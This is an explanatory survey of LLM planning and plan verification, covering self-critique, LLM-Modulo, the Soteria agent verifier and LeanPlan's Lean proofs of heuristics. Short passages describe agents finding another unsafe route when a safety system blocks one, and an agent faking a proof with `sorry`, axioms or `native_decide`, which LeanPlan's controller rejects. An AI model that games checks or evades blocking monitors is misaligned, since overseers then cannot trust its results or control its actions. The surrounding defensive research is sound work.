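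The latest models have not closed this gap. On *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that plan tasks on mobile phones, GPT-6 Astra scored 76.9% and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 37 of 77 long computer tasks, where completing a task means earning at least 95% of the credit. With only 77 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 59%. These benchmarks also test whether an agent can carry out its plan, so not every failure was a planning mistake.

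*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes a clear planning failure. GPT-6 Astra had to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put a bowl inside. It opened the drawer, which then blocked the robot's way to the bowl. Each step was sensible on its own, but the first removed a condition that the second needed. A classical planner with an accurate explicit world model would have rejected that order.

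Planning is different again when actions involve continuous quantities. Li and Kingsford (2026), in *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains*, wrote 189 tasks about mixing liquids. Pouring *v* litres from vessel A into vessel B, which already holds *V* litres, changes the concentration of each liquid in B to

(*V* × concentration in B + *v* × concentration in A) / (*V* + *v*)

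The planner has to calculate *v*, the amount to pour from vessel A. It cannot list every possible action, because *v* can be any amount up to what A contains. For example, to make 5 litres of a mixture that is 40% one liquid, 40% a second and 20% a third, it can pour 2, 2 and 1 litres from vessels that each hold one pure liquid. Li and Kingsford checked each plan with a program that replayed the pours and allowed an error of 0.05 litres.

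With a standard step-by-step prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 95.1% of the tasks in which liquids could go straight to their target, but only 33.3% of the tasks in which liquids had to pass through an intermediate vessel. In the latter tasks, the plan must choose both the mixture in the intermediate vessel and how much of it to pour, so one unknown multiplies another.

The second figure rose to 87.4% when the prompt told the model to work out each missing quantity before acting and to write down the contents of every vessel after each pour. Li and Kingsford had switched off the models' reasoning mode to compare prompts fairly, so the lower figure probably understates what Claude Sonnet 4.6 can do. They found some familiar errors in failed attempts by two weaker models. For example, one plan included pouring from a vessel that an earlier step had emptied.

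Predicting the result of a plan seems easier for language models than finding a plan. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) measures the plan length at which a model's success rate in small grid worlds falls to 50%. That length was about 30 actions for Kimi-K2.5, 23 to 25 for the Claude models and 9 for GPT-5.4. Yet when two of the models were given sequences of 26 or more actions, they predicted the final state correctly 77% and 93% of the time.

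## Checking a plan from inside and from outside the language model

Language models might be able to catch their own planning mistakes if they are better at predicting a plan's result than at finding a plan. Checking a plan needs no search, because the model only has to simulate the actions in order, as the plan validator VAL does. Several early systems relied on this idea and had a language model criticise and revise its own answers. Kambhampati's group doubted that this would work, arguing that if a language model retrieves likely text instead of computing an answer, checking should be no easier for it than planning.

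### GPT-4 as its own critic

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld tasks. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a separate call to GPT-4 checked it. If the check failed, GPT-4 received the criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. It solved 40 tasks with a single attempt, 55 with this loop, and 88 when the plan validator VAL checked the plans instead.

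Self-critique raised the score, although some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts. The bigger problem was that GPT-4's approval was weak evidence that a plan was valid. It approved 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so 41% of the plans it approved were invalid.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of loop on 100 tasks from each of four domains. Two of the domains were the ordinary version of Blocksworld and the version with misleading names. The third was graph colouring, in which the solver gives each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points match. The fourth was the Game of 24, in which the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The last two columns of the table come from larger sets of answers that GPT-4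 judged.

| Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4 as checker | Solved with a sound checker | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 15% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 97% | 0.5% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 96% | 7% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 21% | 10% |

Self-critique lowered the score in three of the four domains. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct answer, so the system discarded early correct answers and had worse ones when it ran out of rounds. A checker that never rejects a correct answer cannot lower the score this way, because it would accept any answer GPT-4 got right at the first attempt.

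A checker's overall accuracy can hide such failures. GPT-4's verdicts on Mystery Blocksworld were right 79.6% of the time, but a program that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%. In graph colouring, a program that rejected every answer would have scored 76.4%, higher than GPT-4's 72.4%.

The two studies seem to disagree about Blocksworld, where GPT-4 accepted 84% of the invalid plans in 2023 and 19% in 2024. This is probably partly because the 2023 figure counts only final plans. The loop stops as soon as GPT-4 approves a plan, so it has approved most of the final plans. If its mistakes were independent, a checker that wrongly accepts 19% of invalid plans would accept at least one out of 15 about 95% of the time, so repeated attempts can let most failures through even when the error rate for a single plan looks tolerable.

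GPT-4's explanations were no more reliable than its verdicts. In graph colouring, it criticised colourings by citing edges that did not exist. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

### Stricter instructions and newer models

In these experiments, GPT-4 had no set procedure for criticising a plan. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro carry out VAL's procedure in words. For every action, the model had to copy out the preconditions from the domain file, state whether they held, and write down the resulting state.

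When the language model checked its own plans, the share of valid plans on the 600 Blocksworld tasks from PlanBench rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the system took a majority of five verdicts. The same loop with VAL as the checker reached 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

Most of the improvement from self-critique depended on the full instructions. On tasks with up to seven blocks, ten rounds of self-critique with those instructions raised Gemini's score from about 56% to 79.5%. The score ended at 57.5% when the prompt only told the model to verify the plan by reasoning step by step. The negative results for GPT-4 may therefore be due as much to the prompts as to the model.

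Still, accepting invalid plans remained the most common error. It matters more than the two-point gap between self-critique and VAL suggests, because the model, unlike VAL, approves some invalid plans, and the user cannot tell them from valid ones.

Bohnet and colleagues used models from October 2024. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested a reasoning model as a checker, but only on single verdicts, not in a loop. On a simplified version of PlanBench's plan-checking task, GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting was right 99.6% of the time, and GPT-4o 80.4%. The reported figures imply that GPT-5 accepted about one invalid plan in 200.

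Ramani and colleagues also had the models translate each plan into a formal description, which a conventional verification program then tested. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 95.9%, not counting the 6.9% of cases that produced no verdict. The program was dependable, but some of GPT-5's descriptions did not match the plan. The reliability of an outside check therefore depends as much on who or what writes the description as on the checker.

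Developers can also train a model to check answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after such training. This suggests that language models can check plans, although nothing guarantees that any particular verdict is correct.

A model may also fail to check when it has the chance. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* had agents act one step at a time and let them look at the current state whenever they wanted. An impossible action, meaning one with an unmet precondition, ended the attempt, as it might in a setting where mistakes are dangerous. The agents changed the state far more often than they looked at it, and most failed attempts ended with an impossible action. The best success rate was 40%, compared with 78% when the models wrote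 out a full plan in advance.

The step-by-step version cannot be harder in principle, because an agent could read the task, write a full plan and then execute it. Adding a critic, or a memory of the agent's reflections on its mistakes, did not improve on the basic agent. The models were not among the strongest available, so newer ones may well look more often.

### Plans that a transformer can learn to check

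Whether a model can learn to check plans reliably also depends on the domain's rules. No training set contains plans of every length, so a model has to learn from short plans a method that also works on long ones. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that transformers can do this in some planning domains but not in others.

They can do it in *well-formed* domains, where every effect listed for an action changes something whenever the action is possible. The truck example is well-formed because loading a package always removes it from the city it was in and puts it in a truck it was not already in.

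Sarrof and colleagues illustrate the difference with coloured balls in bags. Suppose the rules allow adding red to a bag only when it contains no red, and removing red only when it does. Additions and removals must then alternate, so simple counting gives the current state:

red now (1 or 0) = red at the start (1 or 0) + additions − removals

A transformer can learn to count like this because attention can combine information from the whole text with equal weight. To check a plan, it needs such a count for each precondition and each part of the goal. In the faulty delivery plan that begins by loading in Lille, the count for "package in Lille" is 0 at the first action, so the precondition fails. Counts after an impossible action may be wrong, but the failed precondition is already enough to reject the plan.

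Now suppose the rules also allow adding red when the bag already contains it, which has no effect. After two additions and then one removal, the count is 2 − 1 = 1, but the bag contains no red. The checker has to find the last addition or removal of red, here the removal, and ignore everything before it, however many irrelevant actions came after.

Sarrof and colleagues show that checking plans in some STRIPS domains includes a problem called FlipFlop, which requires finding the last relevant symbol in the input. An ordinary program would do this by overwriting the old value. Earlier work had proved that FlipFlop lies outside the class of problems for which Sarrof and colleagues' theory predicts success on longer inputs, and had found that transformers do fail on it as inputs grow.

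They also studied actions whose effects depend on the current state. In the game Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours between on and off. To determine whether a light is on, the checker must compute whether it has been switched an odd or even number of times, which transformers also fail to learn for long inputs.

To test the theory, Sarrof and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks to check plans of up to 100 actions, then tested them on plans of up to 200. Accuracy stayed high in the well-formed domains, fell with length when the rules allowed adding a colour that was already there, and was no better than chance in Lights Out. They then rewrote Lights Out with a separate action for each combination of lights, so that pressing a corner light became eight different actions. This made the description well-formed without changing the game, and the network checked the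 longer plans perfectly.

Many planning tasks have this form. According to Sarrof and colleagues, 70% of the domains in a 2023 planning competition for learning systems come with task generators that produce only well-formed tasks.

The positive theorem assumes an idealised training procedure that finds the simplest network consistent with all the short examples. Real training isn't guaranteed to do this, so the theorem doesn't show that any existing model is a sound checker. The negative result is also limited, because the networks in the experiments gave their verdict immediately. A model that writes down the full state after each action, as Gemini did for Bohnet and colleagues, only has to look at the latest state. It may therefore avoid having to find the last action that mattered, provided it copies the state correctly each time.

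### How often an approved plan is wrong

How much a verdict is worth depends on the plans as well as the checker. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of valid plans and 10% of invalid ones. If a share *p* of the proposed plans is valid, the share of accepted plans that are wrong is

0.10(1 − *p*) / (0.95*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to 10,000 proposed plans. The first row uses Gemini 3.1 Pro's 68% success rate in the comparison with classical planners, and the second uses 5%, close to GPT-4.1's rate in the same comparison.

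| Valid plans among 10,000 | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,800 | 6,460 | 320 | 5% |
| 500 | 475 | 950 | 67% |

The checker is the same in both rows. The weaker planner produces so many invalid plans that the 10% the checker accepts outnumber the valid ones. A sound checker accepts no invalid plans, so the last column would be 0% in both rows.

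GPT-5's much more accurate verdicts would help a great deal. At the error rates implied by Ramani and colleagues' results, about 0.2% of accepted plans would be invalid in the first case and 8% in the second. A user who tests a checker on a balanced set of plans and then applies it to a hard domain could easily miss this difference.

Retrying until the checker accepts a plan doesn't reduce the share of accepted plans that are wrong. If all attempts at a task are equally likely to be valid, the first accepted plan is as likely to be wrong as any other accepted plan. Tasks that need many attempts also tend to be those with few valid plans among the attempts. For a task with no solution, every accepted plan is wrong, and a checker that accepts 10% of invalid plans has a 79% chance of accepting one within 15 attempts.

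The calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the planner's, which is optimistic when one model does both jobs. A model that misreads the loading rule while planning may misread it again while checking. If it does, it will accept far more than 10% of the plans that contain this mistake.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues propose to keep the language model as a source of ideas and give the verdicts to other programs. Their design, called LLM-Modulo, works as follows:

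1. The language model reads the task and proposes a plan.
2. A translation step puts the plan into the format that each critic needs. A language model can do this too.
3. A set of critics tests the plan. *Hard* critics, such as VAL or a program that adds up costs, test whether the plan is correct. *Soft* critics judge matters of style or preference, and may themselves be language models.
4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
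5. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the language model tries again.

The system is sound if its hard critics are sound and together cover everything that makes a plan valid, because a plan must pass all of them to leave the loop. This argument doesn't depend on the language model, so it would hold equally for GPT-3.5, the latest model, or a program that generated actions at random. The guarantee applies only if the user executes the version of the plan that the critics tested. If the translation step changes "Lille" to "London", the critics may approve a valid plan that differs from the one on the user's screen.

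Completeness depends on the proposer, because critics can only reject or improve what it proposes. In theory, a model that picks tokens at random gives every possible text some chance of appearing, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually propose any valid plan that fits within its length limit. A planner that picks actions at random is complete in the same sense. In practice, a valid plan may be so improbable that finding it would take too long. The loop also cannot show that a task is impossible, since rejecting many plans does not rule out a valid one.

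Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient when it can handle the problem. They argue that the loop is still useful because many real problems do not fit into one planner's language. It is often easier to write several separate critics, say for budget, timing and safety, than one solver that handles all three. They compare this to planning NASA space missions, where different experts and programs each certify that they found no problem with a plan.

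On a travel-planning benchmark, the best existing methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced acceptable plans for only 0.7% of requests. Adding critics that checked the budget and other constraints raised the success rate about sixfold within ten rounds, to about 4%.

In this design, experts check the model of the domain once, and users clarify what they want at the start of each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated criticism of plans because it would take too much of people's time, and because a person who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the solution. They call the second problem the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious cues.

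### What retries and feedback add

If each attempt has a chance *p* of being valid, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A 99% chance of at least one success takes five attempts at *p* = 68% and 90 at *p* = 5%. With a sound checker, failed attempts only use up time and money, because the system discards them.

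Stechly and colleagues measured this by asking GPT-4 the same question repeatedly, without feedback, until a sound checker accepted an answer. The table compares their results with the formula's values if *p* is the same for every task.

| Task | Solved in one attempt | Formula for 15 attempts | Measured with 15 attempts | Measured with 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 99.95% | 68% | 72% |
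| Graph colouring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 44% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% | 14% |

The formula is far too optimistic because tasks differ in difficulty. If GPT-4 had a 57% chance on 70 of the Blocksworld tasks and no chance on the other 30, its average would be 40%, but it would never solve more than 70% of the tasks, however many attempts it made. The formula holds for repeated attempts at one task, using that task's *p*, but not for a whole benchmark, using the average *p*.

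Feedback can raise *p* from one attempt to the next. In Stechly and colleagues' experiments, the content of the feedback made little difference in graph colouring and the Game of 24. Their Blocksworld results suggest that it can matter, despite their conclusion that it made surprisingly little difference. GPT-4 solved 60% of the Blocksworld tasks when the checker reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when it also identified the first mistake. In the 2023 experiment, which used only 50 tasks, the figures were 74% and 86%. Identifying every mistake was no better than identifying the first, perhaps because later errors often follow from it.

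Kambhampati and colleagues report similar gains from VAL's feedback in earlier tests. Within 15 rounds of feedback, the share of tasks solved rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in a logistics domain, but only to about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where valid proposals were rare even before feedback.

On difficult tasks, a stronger language model gains more from repeated checking and correction. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined VAL with a program that guesses which goal a plan is aimed at, and allowed up to five rounds of correction. GPT-4o improved from 35.5% to 69.5% on ordinary Blocksworld, but only from 0% to 3.8% on the Mystery version. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 99.1% to 100% on the ordinary version and from 43.3% to 65.5% on the Mystery version.

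Checking each move is not enough, because a sequence of valid moves may never reach the goal. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), an outside program ensured that models made only valid moves in a set of puzzles, but no model solved any of them. GPT-5 mini averaged nearly 47 moves per puzzle but got only about six moves closer to the goal. Most of the models ended up looping through the same states. A classical planner avoids this by recording the states it has visited, which a move checker does not do.

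A plan that passes validation can still be poor. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), language models planned sequences of calls to software tools and had one chance to repair a plan that failed validation. Even with this repair step, 23% of planning turns with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b ended in an invalid plan, compared with 4% for GPT-5 mini. On tasks where every plan passed validation, a search-based planner still did better than the language models by about ten percentage points. Some of the language models' plans took unnecessary steps or changed things in the wrong order, and the validator had no rule against either.

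### Checking an agent's plan before and during execution

VAL simulates one sequence of actions from a known starting state. An agent that handles airline bookings cannot plan a single fixed sequence, because the booking database's answers are unknown in advance. Its plan needs branches for the possible answers, and a checker has to cover every branch.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for such agents that uses two kinds of rule. A *tool contract* states what a software tool requires and what it must return, much like the preconditions and effects of an action. A *policy specification* restricts the order of calls and the data that passes between them. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger has not yet flown any part of the trip, and the refund amount must come from the booking record, not be made up by the language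 model. A language model drafts these rules from the company's documents, and people then go through the policy clause by clause to correct the drafts and add what is missing.

When a request arrives, the language model writes a plan as a small program with branches. Soteria translates the plan and the rules into logical statements and passes them to Dafny, an automated program verifier, which tries to prove three things:

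- Every tool call satisfies its contract.
- The plan cannot get stuck before it reaches an end point.
- Every possible path through the plan follows the policies.

To check a contract, Soteria keeps track of what must be true at each point in the plan, whatever the tools return. For every call, Dafny has to prove that

(what is known at this point) and (the condition for taking this branch) ⇒ (what the tool requires)

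He and colleagues give the example of a plan for cancelling a reservation. The plan looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer made it, cancels it if that was at most 24 hours ago, and otherwise refuses. It can't get stuck, because these two cases cover every possible time. But it never checks whether the passenger has already flown. Dafny finds this error before the agent does anything to the booking, and Soteria sends the language model a description of the error so that the model can repair the plan.

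Soteria keeps plans short with a library of smaller plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. Each has its own contract, so a larger plan can use it like a single tool, and Dafny doesn't have to prove its contents again.

Proving that a plan follows the rules does not guarantee that the agent will, because the agent is a language model and may depart from the plan. Some plans also still contain unproved parts when the repair attempts run out. Soteria therefore uses a monitor that checks each call just before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule. If a tool returns something that violates its contract, Soteria stops the whole task, because the proof depends on that contract being correct.

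An agent needs both the monitor and the advance check. A monitor works only from what has happened so far. It can block a forbidden cancellation, but by then an earlier, permitted step may have left the agent with no permitted way to finish. Checking the whole plan beforehand can reveal such dead ends. If the monitor later blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for the steps that remain open.

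In tests on 207 tasks with four language models, agents using Soteria followed the rules in every case, while the best result for any other method was 93%. The design nearly guarantees this, because the monitor blocks anything that would break the rules He and colleagues used to measure conformance. Violations of unwritten rules would not have counted. Soteria also completed more tasks, which is the more informative result. Its success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's, or 1.7 times as high on average.

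That contrasts with an earlier finding about blocking actions without a verified plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents. In one of them, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that used tools for customer transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked one unsafe route, the agents often found another. Dantas and colleagues call the loss in task completion the "verifier tax", but rate the certainty of the evidence as very low because it comes from a single study.

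Soteria's results suggest that agents can avoid much of this penalty if they have a verified alternative when a call fails. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models, tasks and rules. People also corrected Soteria's specifications, and its guarantee covers only the rules they wrote.

### The same division of labour in mathematics

Kambhampati and colleagues point out that FunSearch and AlphaGeometry, two systems for mathematical problems, already worked like LLM-Modulo: a language model proposed ideas and a separate program tested them. A much larger example followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge had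 found the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lean's checker tests every step, so nobody had to read all those lines or trust Claude's reasoning. People only had to check that the proven statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relied on no extra assumptions.

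## Language models that write heuristics, programs and proofs

In the LLM-Modulo loop, a language model writes a plan for each task, and other programs check it. A language model can also write one program for a whole domain, which then handles every task there without calling the model again. This program may be a heuristic that guides a planner's search, or it may produce the plans itself. Researchers can test it or prove theorems about it before anyone relies on it.

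### Heuristics in Python

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models a domain file, two example tasks and sample heuristics for two other domains, and asked for a Python heuristic. They sent the same prompt 25 times and kept the heuristic that solved the most training tasks. The planner used it in *greedy best-first search*, which always expands the state with the lowest heuristic value, regardless of the path taken to reach it. This often finds a plan sooner than A*, but the plan may not be optimal.

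Corrêa and colleagues tested heuristics written by DeepSeek-R1 in a slow planner built for teaching. The planner solved 373 of 720 competition tasks with these heuristics, and 243 with FF, a standard heuristic that ignores the facts that actions delete. Fast Downward, a planner with optimized code, solved 324 with the best of six traditional heuristics. Language model fees for all the experiments came to about $7.

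Some of the heuristics were poor. In Floortile, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic solved 4 tasks, while FF solved 10. But as with A*, a poor heuristic cannot make a plan invalid. Suppose a model wrote a heuristic for the truck example that preferred states where the package is still in Paris. The search would try the wrong moves first, but it would never load the package in Lille while the package was in Paris. With only 12 states to search, it would still soon find a plan that delivers the package.

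A misleading heuristic can also lengthen plans. In Miconic, the lift domain, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic solved all 90 tasks, compared with 74 for FF, but its plans became longer than FF's as the tasks grew.

The remaining danger is that a heuristic gives a state an infinite value, which makes the planner discard it permanently. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) replace infinite values with a large finite number, so the search postpones these states instead of discarding them. They prove that greedy search is then sound with any heuristic, and complete if the number of states is finite.

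Chen and colleagues also had language models write programs that choose each action directly. The planner gives the program a list of the actions possible in the current state. If the program fails or returns something not on the list, the planner picks a listed action at random. This method is sound for the same reason as the "stupidest possible algorithm" from Silver's lecture, but it is not complete, because a bad program may keep choosing actions forever without reaching the goal. These guarantees hold even if nobody reads the model's code, provided the code only returns a number or an action and cannot alter the planner's own data.

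### Repairing a heuristic with counterexamples

*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) tested heuristics written by a language model for a property called *directness* instead of scoring them by the number of training tasks solved, because a score such as 60 out of 99 doesn't show the model what is wrong with its heuristic. A heuristic *h* is direct if a planner that only makes moves that lower *h* always has another such move until it reaches the goal. With a direct heuristic, this method, called hill climbing, reaches the goal without backtracking.

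When a heuristic failed the test, the language model received the state where the planner got stuck and the values of all neighbouring states. In one Blocksworld case, block 1 stood on block 2 and block 3 on block 4, and the goal was to swap blocks 1 and 3. The model's first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gave 4. After the arm lifted either block, the heuristic also counted the other block as an obstacle and rose to 5, so every possible move appeared to increase the distance to the goal. The repaired heuristic accounted for the deadlock from the start and gave 6, which fell to 5 after the arm lifted either block.

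Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about three attempts per domain to write a heuristic that passed the test on the training tasks. Hill climbing with these heuristics solved 623 of 900 test tasks on average. Greedy search with the best of 25 unrepaired heuristics solved 573, and FF solved 298. Only one of 2,700 test runs got stuck, and all the other failures were timeouts.

Only a proof can guarantee that a heuristic is direct on tasks larger than the training tasks it was tested on. Even on a training task, the test counted a heuristic as direct if it found no counterexample within 30 seconds, so it could have missed one.

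### How LeanPlan gets a proof

The same group's LeanPlan aims at optimal plans, so it needs admissible heuristics. Testing is especially weak evidence of admissibility, because a single overestimate in a single state can lead A* to a suboptimal plan. LeanPlan therefore requires a proof with every heuristic:

1. A conventional program translates the PDDL domain into Lean. No language model takes part, so none can mistranslate the rules.
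2. A coding agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, receives the translation, the training tasks and a library of general proofs. It writes a heuristic, a list of assumptions about the tasks, and a proof that the heuristic is admissible under those assumptions. It can run the planner, look for counterexamples and revise its work as often as it likes.
3. Lean's *kernel*, the small program at its core that checks proofs, accepts or rejects the proof.
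4. A controller program searches the agent's files for forbidden shortcuts, rebuilds everything and runs the planner on the training tasks.
5. For each new task, LeanPlan tests whether the assumptions hold and then runs A* with the heuristic. This step needs no language model and no new proof.

The agent has to prove that *h* is 0 in every goal state and that it is consistent, which together imply that it is admissible. The proof must cover every reachable state of every task that meets the assumptions, however large. The planner runs the same Lean code that the proof covers, so there is no separate version of the heuristic that could differ from it. Theorems that LeanPlan uses for all domains then establish that any plan A* returns is valid and optimal.

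An agent asked for a Lean proof could submit a file that compiles without proving the claim. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof and only gives a warning. It also accepts new axioms, including one stating that the heuristic is admissible. The controller rejects files that contain `sorry`, the similar placeholder `admit`, new axioms, or `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and accepts the result without a full check by the kernel.

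A heuristic that always returns 0 is admissible but useless, so the controller requires more than correctness. LeanPlan must also solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion and expand fewer states in total on the tasks that both solve.

### The lift heuristic

For Miconic, the agent's heuristic is

*h* = 2|*W*| + |*R*| + |*F*|

*W* is the set of passengers still waiting, *R* is the set of passengers riding in the lift, and the bars mean "number of". *F* is the set of floors the lift still has to visit: the floors where passengers are waiting and the destinations of everyone not yet delivered, except the floor where the lift is now. A waiting passenger needs two actions, boarding and leaving, and a riding passenger needs only one, leaving.

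In a small competition task, the lift is on floor 1 and one passenger is waiting on floor 2 to go to floor 3. The lift can travel between any two floors in one action.

| Action | Waiting | Riding | Floors to visit | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 0 | 2 and 3 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |
| move to floor 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| passenger boards | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| move to floor 3 | 0 | 1 | none | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
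| passenger leaves | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

Here *h* equals the true remaining cost throughout. To prove admissibility in general, the agent had to show that no action ever lowers *h* by more than 1:

- A move changes neither *W* nor *R*, and it removes at most one floor from *F*, the one where the lift arrives.
- Boarding turns a waiting passenger into a riding one, so 2|*W*| + |*R*| falls by 1. *F* doesn't shrink, because the passenger boards on the lift's current floor, which *F* already excludes.
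- Leaving lowers |*R*| by 1, and *F* again stays the same because the passenger leaves on the current floor.

The heuristic can underestimate. If one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3 and another from floor 3 to floor 2, it gives 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan has seven actions, because the lift has to visit one of the floors twice and *F* counts each floor once.

Counting floors separately for each passenger would give the right answer in every task with one passenger, but it can overestimate when there are more. If two passengers both want to go from floor 2 to floor 3, it would give 4 + 4 = 8, although six actions are enough. Anyone who tested it only on tasks with one passenger would miss the error. A proof attempt would fail at the first case above, because moving to floor 2 would lower *h* by 2.

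### Assumptions, and a faulty competition task

The argument about the lift assumes that each passenger has only one destination, which PDDL does not enforce. If a task file gave a passenger two destinations, the heuristic could overestimate by counting both floors when the lift needs to reach only one.

The agent chooses the assumptions that its proof needs, and LeanPlan tests them on every new task before searching. If a task violates any of them, LeanPlan does not use the heuristic. The agent could choose assumptions that exclude all the difficult tasks, so the controller requires the assumptions to hold for every training task.

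These tests exposed a mistake in a Floortile training task from the 2023 planning competition. Robots in Floortile can only enter clear tiles, but the task file listed one tile as both clear and occupied by a robot, so a second robot could have moved onto it. Pereira and colleagues reported the mistake, and the published task no longer contains it. VAL would have accepted a plan that put two robots on that tile, because the plan is valid under the rules as written.

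LeanPlan rejected 3 of its 1,170 test tasks, all in Cisterns, a new domain about moving water between tanks. Scorpion solved one of the three, so LeanPlan's assumptions were slightly stricter than necessary.

### LeanPlan's results

GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic and an accepted proof for each of the 13 domains, ten from the competition and three new ones. The new domains had never been public, so the model could not have learned heuristics for them from published work. The table shows how many test tasks each planner solved within five minutes.

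| Test tasks | Scorpion | LeanPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner (90) | 30 | 72 |
| The nine other competition domains (810) | 191 | 209 |
| The three new domains (270) | 51 | 67 |

LeanPlan solved 281 competition tasks and Scorpion solved 221. Most of that lead comes from the Spanner domain, where LeanPlan's heuristic immediately detects when an agent has walked past a spanner it will need. Scorpion did better in four of the ten competition domains, including Miconic, where it solved 40 tasks and LeanPlan solved 37. LeanPlan's advantage was clearest on tasks with more objects than any training task, of which it solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13.

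LeanPlan had one advantage in this comparison, because its agent had studied each domain beforehand, for 70 minutes and at a cost of $17 on average, whereas Scorpion works from the task description alone. The agent ran only once per domain, so the results don't show how much its heuristics would vary between runs. Still, they show that requiring a proof does not limit a language model to weak heuristics.

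LeanPlan can prove that a plan is optimal but not that a task is unsolvable. Its heuristics return whole numbers, so it represents infinity by 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, and discards any state with a value that high. The heuristic's proof rules out plans with fewer than 2⁴⁰ actions from such a state, but not longer ones. When the search runs out of states, LeanPlan therefore reports only that it found no plan. Few users would want a plan that long, but anyone who needs proof that a task is unsolvable has to use another system.

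### Programs that solve every task in a domain

Some domains need no search. The general recipe for deliveries, for example, works on every suitable map. Planning researchers use the term *generalized plan* for a program that takes any task from such a domain and returns a plan.

In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had language models write such programs in Python. The model first described a strategy in structured English, then followed it to write plans for a few small tasks, which VAL checked. In a domain with trucks and airplanes, the check showed that the strategy left out unloading a package from the truck before loading it onto the plane. The model corrected the strategy before turning it into code. Researchers had to check the programs for 14 domains by hand.

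In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein and colleagues replaced this work by hand with proofs in Lean. As in LeanPlan, a conventional program translates the domain. GPT-5.6 Sol then writes a Lean function, *solve*, and has to prove this theorem about it:

For every starting state *s* and goal *g* that meet the domain constraints, each action in *solve*(*s*, *g*) is possible when the plan reaches it, and the final state satisfies *g*.

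The theorem has to include both parts because the function that computes the final state ignores preconditions. A check of the final state alone would accept the plan that duplicates the package in the truck example.

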